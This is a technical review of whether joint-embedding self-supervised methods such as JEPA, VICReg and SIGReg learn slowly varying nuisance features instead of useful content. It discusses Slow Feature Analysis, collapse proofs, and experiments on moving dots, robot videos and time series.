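# Whether self-supervised representations pick up shortcuts from slowly varying and low-variance signals

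## Self-supervised learning, slow features and shortcuts

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data, using a task derived from the data itself. For example, a network may predict the next moment of a video from the current one, or learn to give similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. Developers then use the trained network for other tasks, such as recognising objects or planning a robot's movements. Without labels to indicate which properties of the input matter, the training task does not guarantee that the network's output records the ones these later tasks need.

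A network that learns from dash-cam footage by predicting what comes next could predict its own next description very well if it described only the clouds, which barely change between frames. It would then leave out the cyclist ahead, who may brake or swerve. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, offered this case as a hypothesis; their experiments used a much simpler dataset of a moving dot. If this happened, nothing built on top of the network could recover the missing information about the cyclist. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a feature missing from the network's description cannot inform a plan, however accurate the network's predictions are.

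### Encoders, pairs and collapse

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $f(x)$. This vector is the representation, which papers also call the latent or the embedding. For a photograph, it typically holds a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the photograph has pixels, so the encoder has to discard some information.

Joint-embedding methods train a network on positive pairs, which are related inputs whose representations should agree, such as two crops of one image or two nearby frames of a video. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also lists masking, blurring, changes of viewpoint and different sensors as ways to produce a pair. These methods compare the two representations and never reconstruct the input. A masked autoencoder, which is a reconstruction method, instead hides parts of an image and trains the network to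 fill in the missing pixels, so its representation has to hold enough information to redraw the image. Joint-embedding methods don't have this requirement, so they don't need to use capacity on details such as every leaf of a tree, but this also raises the concern that they may learn shortcuts.

Some joint-embedding methods, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), add a predictor, a second network $g$ that maps the representation of one part of the data to that of another. Balestriero and LeCun consider the predictor justified only when the two inputs differ in content, as when a robot acts between two camera images. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a recent system of this kind, an encoder maps images to representations, and the predictor forecasts the next representation from the current one and the robot's action.

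Rewarding agreement alone is not enough, because an encoder that gives every input the same vector makes every pair agree perfectly and is useless. This failure is called collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the representations still differ but use only a few of their dimensions. Every joint-embedding method therefore rewards agreement and also includes some way to prevent collapse, and the well-known training losses differ most in how they prevent it.

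The oldest of the losses that matter here is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. It prevents collapse with negative samples, inputs that do not belong with the current one:

$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{s(x_{t+k}, c_t)}{\sum_{x_j \in X} s(x_j, c_t)}\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is a representation of the sequence up to time $t$, $x_{t+k}$ is the true input $k$ steps later, $X$ is a set of $N$ candidates containing that input and $N-1$ negatives, and $s$ is a positive score that the network learns. The loss is the standard classification loss for picking the true input out of the candidates. As *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) describes for image patches, features help with this task if they stay consistent between neighbours and differ between random pairs. A cloud pattern meets both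 conditions when the negatives come from other drives.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, did away with negatives. Their loss is a weighted sum of an invariance term, a variance term and a covariance term. For a batch of $n$ pairs with $d$-dimensional representations $z_i$ and $z'_i$, collected in $Z$ and $Z'$, these are

$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert z_i - z'_i\rVert^2$$

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right)$$

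$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}(Z)^2$$

The invariance term $s$ (unrelated to the score above) pulls the members of a pair together. In the variance term, $z^j$ is the list of values that dimension $j$ takes across the batch, $\gamma$ is a target spread, which Bardes and colleagues set to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. This term is zero once the spread of every dimension reaches the target. $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix of the batch, and the covariance term pushes its off-diagonal entries towards zero, which discourages dimensions from repeating one another. Without the covariance term, an encoder could satisfy the variance term by computing one number per input and copying it into every dimension.

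For a JEPA trained on a sequence of observations $X_t$, Levy and colleagues write the general loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,R(f(X_t))$$

where $R$ is any regulariser against collapse and $\lambda$ its weight. The encoder $f$ appears on both sides of the subtraction. It supplies the predictor's input and also the target that the predictor has to hit, so training can lower the error by improving the forecast or by changing what there is to forecast.

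SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, is the choice of $R$ that Balestriero and LeCun proposed:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} T\left(\{a^{\top} f(x_n)\}_{n=1}^{N}\right)$$

SIGReg draws a set $A$ of random directions, projects the $N$ representations in a batch onto each direction $a$, and computes a statistic $T$ that measures how far the one-dimensional distribution of projections is from a standard bell curve. Minimising the average of $T$ over enough directions pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg therefore targets the full shape of the distribution, whereas VICReg constrains only variances and covariances. Training does not fully reach an isotropic Gaussian, so proofs that assume one describe an idealised case. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not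 Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that features trained this way are not isotropic, partly because the agreement term conflicts with the regulariser.

These methods all prevent complete collapse, but as *MotionJEPA* (2026) points out, that does not ensure that the representation keeps every factor a task needs. Feature suppression is the loss of one feature because another already satisfies the training objective. *H-JEPA* (2026) defines an extreme case, slow-feature collapse, in which the representation depends only on an episode's background and so stays constant throughout the episode. Such an encoder can still give different episodes very different vectors. VICReg's variance term measures spread across a batch, and a batch drawn from many drives can have high variance even if the representation never changes within a drive.

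A nuisance is a property of the input that is irrelevant to the intended use. Clouds, for example, are a nuisance for a driving system but not for a weather forecaster. A shortcut is a feature that satisfies the training objective, or predicts the labels in the training data, but fails the intended use when conditions change. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) lists several names from the video literature for closely related problems: "background bias", "shortcut learning" and "over-reliance on static features".

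### Slow Feature Analysis

The idea of learning from what changes slowly is older than any of these losses. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned it into an algorithm, and Wiskott (2003), in a theoretical supplement also titled *Slow Feature Analysis*, states the underlying problem in full. Given an input signal $x(t)$ with many components, such as the pixels of a film, find functions $g_1, \dots, g_J$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ each

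$$\text{minimise } \Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot{y}_j^{\,2} \rangle$$

$$\text{subject to } \langle y_j \rangle = 0, \quad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \quad \langle y_k y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } k<j$$

Angle brackets mean an average over time and the dot means a time derivative, so $\Delta$ is the mean squared rate of change. The requirements of zero mean and unit variance rule out the trivial solution of a constant output, as the variance term does in VICReg. The last constraint requires the outputs to be uncorrelated, which stops $y_2$ from being a copy of $y_1$. It also orders the outputs by slowness, so $y_1$ is the slowest signal available, $y_2$ is the slowest signal uncorrelated with $y_1$, and so on.

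An example from the web page *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* shows why the functions usually have to be nonlinear. A point in the plane moves quickly back and forth along a parabola, while the parabola itself drifts slowly up and down. Neither coordinate of the point is slow, but if $x_2$ equals $x_1^2$ plus the drift, then $x_2 - x_1^2$ recovers the drift exactly. To find such a combination, the algorithm first expands the signal into all terms of degree one and two, which gives five dimensions here. It then whitens the expanded signal, which means rescaling it to have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Finally, it picks the direction along which the whitened signal changes most slowly.

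With sampled data the derivative becomes a difference between successive points, and the resemblance to modern losses is plain. Suppose an output has zero mean and unit variance, and let $\rho$ be its correlation from one frame to the next. Expanding the square gives

$$\langle (y_{t+1} - y_t)^2 \rangle = 2 - 2\rho$$

An output whose successive values correlate at 0.99 scores 0.02, and one that changes at random with every frame scores 2. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses the same identity for LeJEPA, a training method that combines SIGReg with an agreement term and has no predictor. Once the regulariser fixes the variance, bringing the representations of two views closer together amounts to maximising the correlation between them.

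A learned predictor can model regular motion, so a feature may change a great deal between frames and still add almost nothing to the loss. *H-JEPA* gives a clock and a fan as examples of things that move predictably, and its analysis does not distinguish them from a static background. "Slow" and "predictable" therefore mean different things, although many papers use the words loosely. Slowness also depends on the time step, as Levy and colleagues point out. A traffic light that changes every forty seconds is very slow for a network that compares frames a thirtieth of a second apart, but quite unpredictable for one that compares frames several minutes apart. Still images have no time step, so the counterpart of a slow feature is a property that both crops of a pair share, such as the colour cast of the scanner that produced the picture.

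### Slowness and variance

People often run slowness together with a different property. Slowness concerns change over time within a sequence. Variance, in the sense this report uses for features, concerns how much of the variation in pixel values across the whole dataset a property accounts for. A low-variance feature is one that alters few pixels, or alters many of them only faintly. Every combination of the two occurs in ordinary video:

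| | Large share of pixel variation | Small share of pixel variation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The scenery in a short clip, constant through the clip and different in the next | A camera's faint processing trace, or a speck on the lens |
| Fast | Rain and glare that fill the frame and change with every image | The ball in a game of Pong, or the brake light of a distant car |

A thought experiment with shuffled video frames shows the difference between slowness and variance. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for finding high-variance directions in data, gives the same result for any order of frames because it doesn't use temporal information. Slow Feature Analysis gives a completely different result after shuffling. It also ignores the original variances, since the whitening step sets them all to one. The faint trace of a camera and the scenery behind the road are then ranked only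 by slowness, provided that the expansion in the first step can express both.

Joint-embedding losses are also partly insensitive to how much a feature changes the input. Their variance terms apply to the encoder's output, not to the pixels, so they allow an encoder to amplify a property that changes the pixels by a fraction of a percent until it fills an entire dimension of the representation. A reconstruction loss adds up the error pixel by pixel, so a feature counts roughly in proportion to the pixels it changes. Which features a network learns also depends on its architecture and on how gradient descent proceeds, so they can't be predicted from the loss alone.

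### Readable, displacing, relied upon

"The model has picked up a shortcut" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The value of a nuisance signal may be recoverable from the representation. The nuisance signal may displace features that the representation would otherwise contain. Or a model built on top of the representation may rely on the nuisance signal, so that its outputs change when the signal changes.

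Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a small model trained to recover a known property from frozen representations. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder with InfoNCE on 100 hours of recorded speech from 251 people, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to its output. The classifiers identified the speaker with 97.4% accuracy. For a transcription system, the speaker's identity is a nuisance, and a very slow one, since it does not change during an utterance. Classifiers on the same representation also identified which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken with 64.6% accuracy, against 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on the labels. So a slow nuisance can be almost perfectly readable while much of the fast content is still there. We can't determine from these results whether encoding the speaker's identity caused any of the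 ten-point gap.

Showing that a nuisance signal has displaced another feature requires a comparison. The cleanest method is to train the same architecture twice, on data that differ only in the nuisance, and then probe both encoders for the other feature. Sobal and colleagues did this in their dot experiments. They kept the background fixed throughout each sequence in one condition, changed it with every frame in the other, and probed for the position of the dot. A single encoder that lacks a feature is much weaker evidence, because the network may have been too small, the training too short, or the feature too hard to extract under any conditions.

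To test for reliance, the experimenter changes the nuisance at test time, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the output of the downstream classifier or planner changes. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) frames the problem this way for planning, using test environments with the same dynamics as training but different slow features. Readability does not imply reliance, because a linear classifier can give the relevant direction a weight of zero. Displacement does not imply reliance either, because a planner whose representation omits the cyclist will plan badly even if its output does not depend on the clouds.

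Both positive and negative probe results deserve some suspicion. A linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. When van den Oord and colleagues gave their speech-sound classifier one hidden layer, accuracy on the same frozen representation rose from 64.6% to 72.5%, most of the way to the supervised figure. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. According to Klindt and colleagues, a linear probe can in theory recover the underlying variables exactly only if the encoder has recovered them up to a linear map. They call even that condition necessary but not sufficient for faithful probing.

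A stronger probe has the opposite fault, since it may itself compute features that the experimenter credits to the encoder. An untrained encoder with random weights is a useful control. In the speech experiments, probes on such an encoder reached 27.6% accuracy on speech sounds and 1.87% on speakers, so training accounts for nearly all of the speaker result and a smaller share of the speech-sound result. A probe can also exploit correlations in its own training data. For example, a probe for rain may succeed by detecting the position of the windscreen wipers.

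Probe results also depend on which layer is probed. Bardes and colleagues compute their loss on the output of an extra network, the expander, which they discard after training. They say the expander partly serves to eliminate information that differs between the two representations of a pair. A feature could therefore vanish from the layer where the loss applies but survive in the layer that people use. Sobal and colleagues probe the predictor's output as well as the encoder's, which tests whether a feature persists through several steps of forecasting.

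Researchers take three positions on which features these methods keep. Sobal and colleagues hold that the training objective itself favours slow nuisances over the content a user cares about. Work in the tradition of Wiskott and Sejnowski treats slow and predictable features as the right ones to learn, because the objects in the world change more slowly than the raw signals they produce. Others hold that the result depends mainly on the data. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* focuses on which inputs serve as pairs and as negatives, while Levy and colleagues focus on how far features help to predict one another.

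## The case that joint-embedding objectives prefer slow nuisances

A joint-embedding loss has two competing parts, one that rewards agreement within pairs and one that prevents collapse, and most signals satisfy only one of them. A blank sky that looks the same in every video is easy to predict but doesn't help distinguish the videos, while static that changes with every frame is varied but unpredictable. A signal that stays fixed within a sequence and differs between sequences satisfies both parts. If a lab records a robot arm in a thousand different rooms, the wallpaper is such a signal, because the best prediction is a copy of its current value and a large batch of videos contains hundreds of different values.

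Representing the arm adds prediction error until the predictor learns how the arm responds to commands, and some of the motion may stay unpredictable. The wallpaper is easier to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording. More recordings don't remove this advantage, because they bring new rooms. On the strongest version of this view, an encoder that represents the room and ignores the arm has solved the training problem correctly.

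### How background noise satisfies every term

Sobal and colleagues turned this idea into a short proof in 2022. Suppose that every training video has a noise pattern laid over the picture, drawn once for that video and then held fixed. The proof takes the noise to be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and considers an encoder that copies $D$ of the noise values and discards everything else:

$$f(x_t) = s, \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

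The noise does not change during the video, so $f(x_{t+1}) = s$ as well. The proof also assumes that the predictor, which receives the current representation and an action $a_t$, has become the identity, so $g(s, a_t) = s$. The rest of the proof covers the VICReg losses one at a time.

The prediction loss over $N$ videos and $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g(f(x_t^i), a_t^i) - f(x_{t+1}^i)\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert s^i - s^i\rVert^2 = 0$$

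The variance term measures spread across different videos at the same time step. Each dimension has variance $\sigma^2$ across the batch, so the term is zero once $\sigma$ is large enough to reach the target spread. The encoder can reach it even when the noise is faint by multiplying its output by a constant. The covariance term is also zero, apart from sampling error in a finite batch, because the noise values at different pixels are independent. The total loss is therefore zero, which is the lowest possible value.

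The argument for InfoNCE uses a theorem by Wang and Isola about what happens as the number of negatives $M$ grows. Let $u$ be the encoder's output for a frame and $\hat u$ the predictor's forecast of it, both scaled to unit length, and let $\tau$ be the temperature, a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar vectors. In the limit, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[u^{\top}\hat u\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{u^-}\left[e^{u^{\top}u^-/\tau}\right]\right]$$

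The first part measures alignment and is lowest when the forecast matches the target exactly. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations $u^-$ of other inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere. Copying the noise achieves both, because the identity predictor makes $\hat u = u$, and Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction are evenly spread over the sphere after rescaling to unit length. Sobal and colleagues take their negatives from other videos at the same time step, so the noise pattern always distinguishes the correct target from the negatives.

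### The moving-dot experiments

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Sobal and colleagues made videos of a single dot on a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each video had 17 frames, and each of the 16 actions between them moved the dot by up to 0.14 of the image's width. The background was either uniform random noise or a photograph from the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and it either stayed fixed for the whole video or changed with every frame. A coefficient $\alpha$ set the background's brightness relative to the dot. Individual frames look alike whether the background is fixed or changing, so a background that merely hid the dot would do equal harm in both cases.

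The networks trained on 1 million sequences. A small convolutional encoder turned the first frame into 512 numbers, and a recurrent predictor computed the representations of later frames using only this first representation and the actions. A linear probe, trained on 300,000 sequences, estimated the dot's position at all 17 steps. A high probe error can therefore mean that the encoder omitted the dot or that the predictor failed to track its movement.

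Sobal and colleagues compared a JEPA trained with VICReg, a JEPA trained with the InfoNCE loss from the image method SimCLR, a model that reconstructs pixels, and inverse dynamics, in which the encoder learns by predicting the action taken between two frames. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise, and ran the best with three random seeds.

All the methods found the dot when the background changed with every frame. As this changing noise grew stronger, the two JEPAs kept working with the same hyperparameters, while reconstruction did much worse unless retuned. With a fixed background, both JEPAs failed on random noise and on photographs, whereas reconstruction continued to work up to $\alpha = 1.5$. Inverse dynamics did well throughout.

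A further test removed the noise altogether and put three dots on separate colour channels. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the last stayed still within a video but had a new position in the next. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the recovered position, on a square whose sides have length 1:

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
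| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised training on positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Reconstruction kept both dots, while inverse dynamics kept the controlled dot but lost the stationary one, which carries no information about the action. The success of inverse dynamics in the noise experiments therefore depended on the controlled dot being the only thing the representation needed to capture.

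Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs capture only the stationary dot. The VICReg results support this, since its errors on the moving dots are no better than those from guessing or an untrained network. The SimCLR results are less clear. The random dot moves unpredictably, so even supervised training can do little more than use its starting position, which gives an error of 0.180. SimCLR comes close, with an error of 0.193 on each moving dot. Most likely, its encoder recorded roughly where both dots began, but its predictor did not use the actions and so failed to track the controlled dot. This would still impair planning, but it is a different fault from an encoder that never recorded the dot.

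The three-dot test also rules out the simplest explanation for crowding out, which is that the representation has too few dimensions. Six coordinates are enough to describe the positions of all three dots, and the representation has 512 dimensions.

Sobal and colleagues used small networks, toy videos and two losses, and they list all three among their limitations. Others have since found the same pattern. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* reproduced the fixed-noise failure and extended it to a second architecture. In *MotionJEPA*, a model trained on Pong retained information about the score but not the ball.

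### The gap in the proof

The proof shows that an encoder full of noise reaches the lowest possible loss, but not that useful encoders have a higher loss or that training ends at the noise encoder. In the dot videos, a useful encoder can reach the same loss. One such encoder copies 510 noise values and puts the dot's two coordinates, suitably rescaled, in the remaining dimensions. The action determines exactly how the dot moves, so a predictor that updates the coordinates and copies the noise values makes no error. The variance and covariance terms are zero as before, so this encoder's VICReg loss is also zero.

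*H-JEPA* (October 2026) tries to close the gap in its Appendix L. LeCun and Balestriero, who proposed SIGReg, co-wrote the paper, so this is not outside criticism of the approach. The appendix lists three weaknesses in the 2022 proof: it shows only that the bad encoder attains zero loss, assumes an identity predictor, and covers only Gaussian noise.

The appendix models each image as a function of a hidden state $(b, m_t, r_t)$. The background $b$ is constant within an episode, varies across episodes, and is readable from a single frame. The foreground $m_t$ is whatever the agent controls. It depends on its previous value, the action, and possibly some fresh randomness, such as an unexpected contact. The distractors $r_t$ move unpredictably whatever the agent does, as passers-by might. In these terms, slow-feature collapse means that the encoder's output $z_t$ depends on $b$ alone. To measure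 how close a real encoder comes, the appendix uses the share of the representation's variance that occurs within episodes:

$$\chi(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_b\left[\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}_t(z_t \mid b)\right]}{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}_{b,t}(z_t)}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the variances of all the dimensions. Complete collapse gives $\chi = 0$.

The first result extends the 2022 proof beyond Gaussian noise. Suppose a regulariser depends only on the distribution of single representations, pooled over all videos and times, and does not penalise some distribution $P$. Suppose also that backgrounds vary continuously, so that no single background has positive probability. Then there is a function $U$ that maps each background $b$ to a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers are uniformly distributed, and a function $Q$ that turns uniformly distributed numbers into draws from $P$. In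 one dimension, $Q$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of $P$. The encoder $f(x_t) = Q(U(b))$ is constant within every episode, so copying the current representation predicts the next one perfectly, and the encoder's outputs have distribution $P$.

Therefore, no regulariser of this type, including VICReg's variance and covariance terms, entropy penalties and SIGReg, can exclude slow-feature collapse. A real dataset has finitely many scenes, but a test on a much smaller batch can't detect this. The construction fails outright only when every episode has the same background. However, it only proves that such a solution exists, and $U$ and $Q$ may be so irregular that no real network would learn them.

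The second result removes the assumption about the predictor by considering the best predictor possible. Write $\mathcal{E}(f)$ for the error that this predictor still makes, and $\nu(f)$ for the error that would remain even with full knowledge of the hidden state:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{t+1} - \mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t]\rVert^2 \;\geq\; \nu(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(z_{t+1}\mid b, m_t, r_t, a_t) \;\geq\; 0$$

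The inequality holds because the representation contains no more information than the hidden state, and knowing less can't reduce the remaining uncertainty. The error is zero exactly when the current representation and the action determine the next representation. An encoder that reads only the background meets this condition. One that reads distractors pays for their randomness, and so does one that reads a foreground with randomness of its own. (A feature's cost can also depend on what else the encoder keeps, as Levy and colleagues argue with their set-level account of selection.)

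The objective therefore favours the background over content that is partly unpredictable, but it does not distinguish between the background and a foreground that the actions fully determine. *H-JEPA* states that its theorem does not determine which zero-loss solution training finds. It attributes that outcome to the implicit bias of training, which is the tendency of gradient descent to find some solutions rather than others.

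This matters for the original experiments because the actions fully determine the controlled dot. VICReg's errors on the three dots don't follow the order predicted by the theory as closely as *H-JEPA* claims. The theory assigns no penalty to encoding either the controlled dot or the stationary one, yet VICReg lost the controlled dot as thoroughly as the random one. The figure of 0.235 that *H-JEPA* quotes as chance is the untrained network's error on the controlled dot, and guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.30. The theory explains why VICReg dropped the random dot, but it must have dropped the controlled one because of something about training.

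### Collapse during training on robot videos

The appendix therefore also relies on training runs on DROID, a collection of videos of people operating real robot arms, in which the scene, lighting and objects change every episode. *H-JEPA* trained single-level models with a prediction loss and SIGReg, using five regulariser strengths and three seeds for each. In all fifteen runs the predictor came to ignore the actions. Replacing them with those of another episode changed its forecasts by less than 5%. In every run that passed epoch 50, $\chi$ ended between 0.008 and 0.016, so at least 98% of the variance lay between episodes.

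Collapse set in around epoch 7 with the weakest regulariser and around epoch 48 with the strongest. *H-JEPA* tracked how closely the arm paths planned with each model followed a human expert's, on a scale where 100% is the expert's path, zero is an arm that stays still, and negative values are worse than that. At the strongest setting, the score rose to about 8% and then fell to about −81%. A decline after a small initial gain is what one would expect if the loss pulls training towards the background, and would not occur if the network had merely failed to find the arm.

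These runs don't settle whether gradient descent favours the background when the losses are equal, because on DROID the losses probably aren't equal. When *H-JEPA* trained a model that kept the arm, about half of the frame-to-frame change in its representation remained unpredictable. Encoding the arm therefore added prediction error that encoding the room did not. In Cube, a simulated task whose scene barely varies, training without a remedy did not collapse. Only 28% of the variance there lay between episodes, against 75% on DROID. The comparison fits the theory, but the two tasks differ in much more than scene variety, so the 2022 comparison of fixed and changing backgrounds remains the cleaner test of that factor.

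Two further results in the appendix concern how large a penalty collapse carries. SIGReg can notice repetition if a single test pools several moments of the same video. A collapsed encoder then supplies $T$ copies of each vector, which multiplies the expected test statistic by $T$. If $\kappa$ is the statistic's expected value on healthy data and $\lambda$ the regulariser's weight, the extra penalty is

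$$\Delta = \lambda (T-1)\kappa$$

All fifteen runs included this penalty and collapsed anyway. When each test instead looks at one moment across many videos, the penalty is zero.

An inverse-dynamics term penalizes collapse much more heavily, because a representation that never changes within an episode can't be used to tell which action occurred. If the actions have unit variance in each dimension and the scene gives no clue to them, the action-prediction loss of a collapsed encoder is at least 1, whatever the batch size. With a weight of 50, collapse then adds at least 50 to the total loss. Models trained with this term reached a planning score of about 31% on DROID, but $\chi$ was only 0.12, so most of the variance still lay between episodes. The bound doesn't determine which other features survive, so it doesn't explain why models trained with inverse dynamics lose the stationary dot.

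*H-JEPA* also tried rewarding any change between consecutive frames, at three strengths. The predictor's output then depended on the actions, and $\chi$ rose to 0.84 and 0.92 at the two higher strengths. Yet in planning, none of these models did clearly better than keeping the arm still. A reward for change can favour unpredictable motion as well as the arm's, so a representation can vary and still be of little use.

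### Quantities that never change along a trajectory

A related argument comes from work on time series such as sensor readings. Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2025), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, asked why JEPA representations of such data tend to cluster by the type of process that produced them. Their analysis uses the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$, which takes a function of the current state and returns its expected value $\Delta$ steps later:

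$$(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x) = \mathbb{E}[\psi(x_{t+\Delta})\mid x_t = x]$$

An eigenfunction is a function that the operator only rescales, $\mathcal{K}\psi = \mu\psi$, where the eigenvalue $\mu$ is the scaling factor. For a real eigenfunction with zero mean and unit variance, the best forecast is $\mu\psi(x_t)$, with mean squared error $1-\mu^2$. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives an error of 0.75, one of 0.99 gives about 0.02, and one of 1 gives no error.

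Ruiz-Morales and colleagues assume that the data come from $r$ regimes that never mix, so that a series that begins in one regime stays there. The indicator function of a regime is 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. It never changes along a trajectory, so its eigenvalue is 1. They also assume a linear predictor, a matrix $M$, which lets them split the loss into two parts:

$$L(f,M) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Mf(x_t) - (\mathcal{K}f)(x_t)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert(\mathcal{K}f)(x_t) - f(x_{t+\Delta})\rVert^2$$

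The first part is the predictor's error in predicting the average future, and the second is the randomness around that average. Both are zero when the encoder outputs the regime indicators and the predictor copies them.

As with the copied noise, this shows that such an encoder is optimal, but other encoders may be too. An encoder that tracks the phase of a pure sine wave also reaches zero loss if the matrix $M$ rotates the phase forward. The proof also assumes that $M$ acts as the identity on the representation in order to conclude that the encoder must learn invariants. The idealised loss has no term to prevent collapse, so a constant output minimises it too, and the theorem alone does not predict clusters.

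Ruiz-Morales and colleagues used 10,000 series from each of 18 synthetic regimes, including sine waves, square waves, trends and random processes. They sorted the representations into 18 clusters and measured purity, the share of series whose regime is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 65.48% for a JEPA with a nonlinear predictor and 38.81% for a reconstruction-based autoencoder with an identical encoder. The context and target windows shared 512 of their 768 time steps. This overlap may also reward features that stay the same, though the paper reports satisfactory results without it.

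In a version with a linear predictor $M$ that started as the identity, $M$ stayed within about 2% of the identity. When $M$ started from random values, training reached the same low loss and still produced visible clusters, but $M$ was no longer close to the identity. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues attribute this to a change of basis, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the identity is the same matrix in every basis. Either $M$ differed from the identity only in directions that the representation did not use, or the encoder had also learned features that change over time.

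*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives some support for extending the argument from the loss to the course of training. It finds that training a representation to predict itself can act as a gradient-based spectral decomposition of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other. If training picks out the components with the largest eigenvalues first, it learns persistent features before those that fade or fluctuate. This would help to explain why networks drop perfectly predictable content, although an oscillation that never fades has an eigenvalue as large in magnitude as that of a constant background.

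Ruiz-Morales and colleagues see the tendency to keep invariants as an advantage. The invariant in their data is the type of process that generated each series, and they propose using it to identify regimes and detect anomalies.

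## The case that slow features are the ones worth learning

Ruiz-Morales and colleagues see a preference for lasting features as an advantage, an idea older than deep learning. It starts from the observation that sensor readings often change faster than the things they record. When a camera films a dog trotting behind a picket fence, a single pixel flips between white paint and brown fur several times a second, while the dog stays the same and its position changes smoothly. A quantity that stays steady while the pixels flicker is more likely to describe the dog than the light reaching one point on the sensor.

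### Slowness as a clue to causes

Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott (2011) apply this argument to vision. The signal from the retina varies strongly with an object's distance, position, viewing angle and lighting, but a high-level representation of the object's identity should stay constant. According to Wiskott (2003), models based on slowness have reproduced properties of cells in the primary visual cortex, which gives the argument some biological support. Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber (2011) make a stronger claim in *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis*, where they describe the outputs of Slow Feature Analysis as representing the "underlying causes of changes" in the sensory input.

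This claim is more plausible because the algorithm restricts the learned functions to one instant at a time, as the web page *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* points out. The functions can't produce a slow output by averaging over time, which would make any signal slow, even pure static. An output can therefore be slow only if each frame, taken alone, contains information about something slow. Since the output can't be constant either, it has to track a property of the scene that persists for a while and then changes.

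A slowly varying property need not be useful. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that the same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size, rotation or contrast, depending only on its training films. The network generalised to new objects after training on a few, but performed worse when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

The argument also doesn't show that a slowly changing feature must represent an object, even if objects change slowly. A speck on the lens changes more slowly than anything in the scene. Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2012) note that Slow Feature Analysis is guaranteed to find the optimal solution within the set of functions it searches. But optimal here means slowest, so the guarantee applies whether that solution represents a speck or an object.

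### Predicting further ahead

Van den Oord and colleagues brought the idea into modern self-supervised learning. A network that predicts only the next moment can rely on the local smoothness of the signal. To predict further ahead, it has to infer more of the global structure, because moments further apart share less information. They call features that span many time steps "often more interesting", giving as examples phonemes and intonation in speech, objects in images and the story line of a book.

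Their speech experiments give some support, because the network learned much about speech sounds only when it had to predict more than 20 milliseconds ahead. It produced one representation every 10 milliseconds, and they varied how many steps ahead it had to predict. With 2 steps, a linear classifier identified the speech sound with 28.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 27.6% it reached with an untrained network. Accuracy rose to 57.6% with 4 steps and 64.6% with 12, then slipped to 63.8% with 16.

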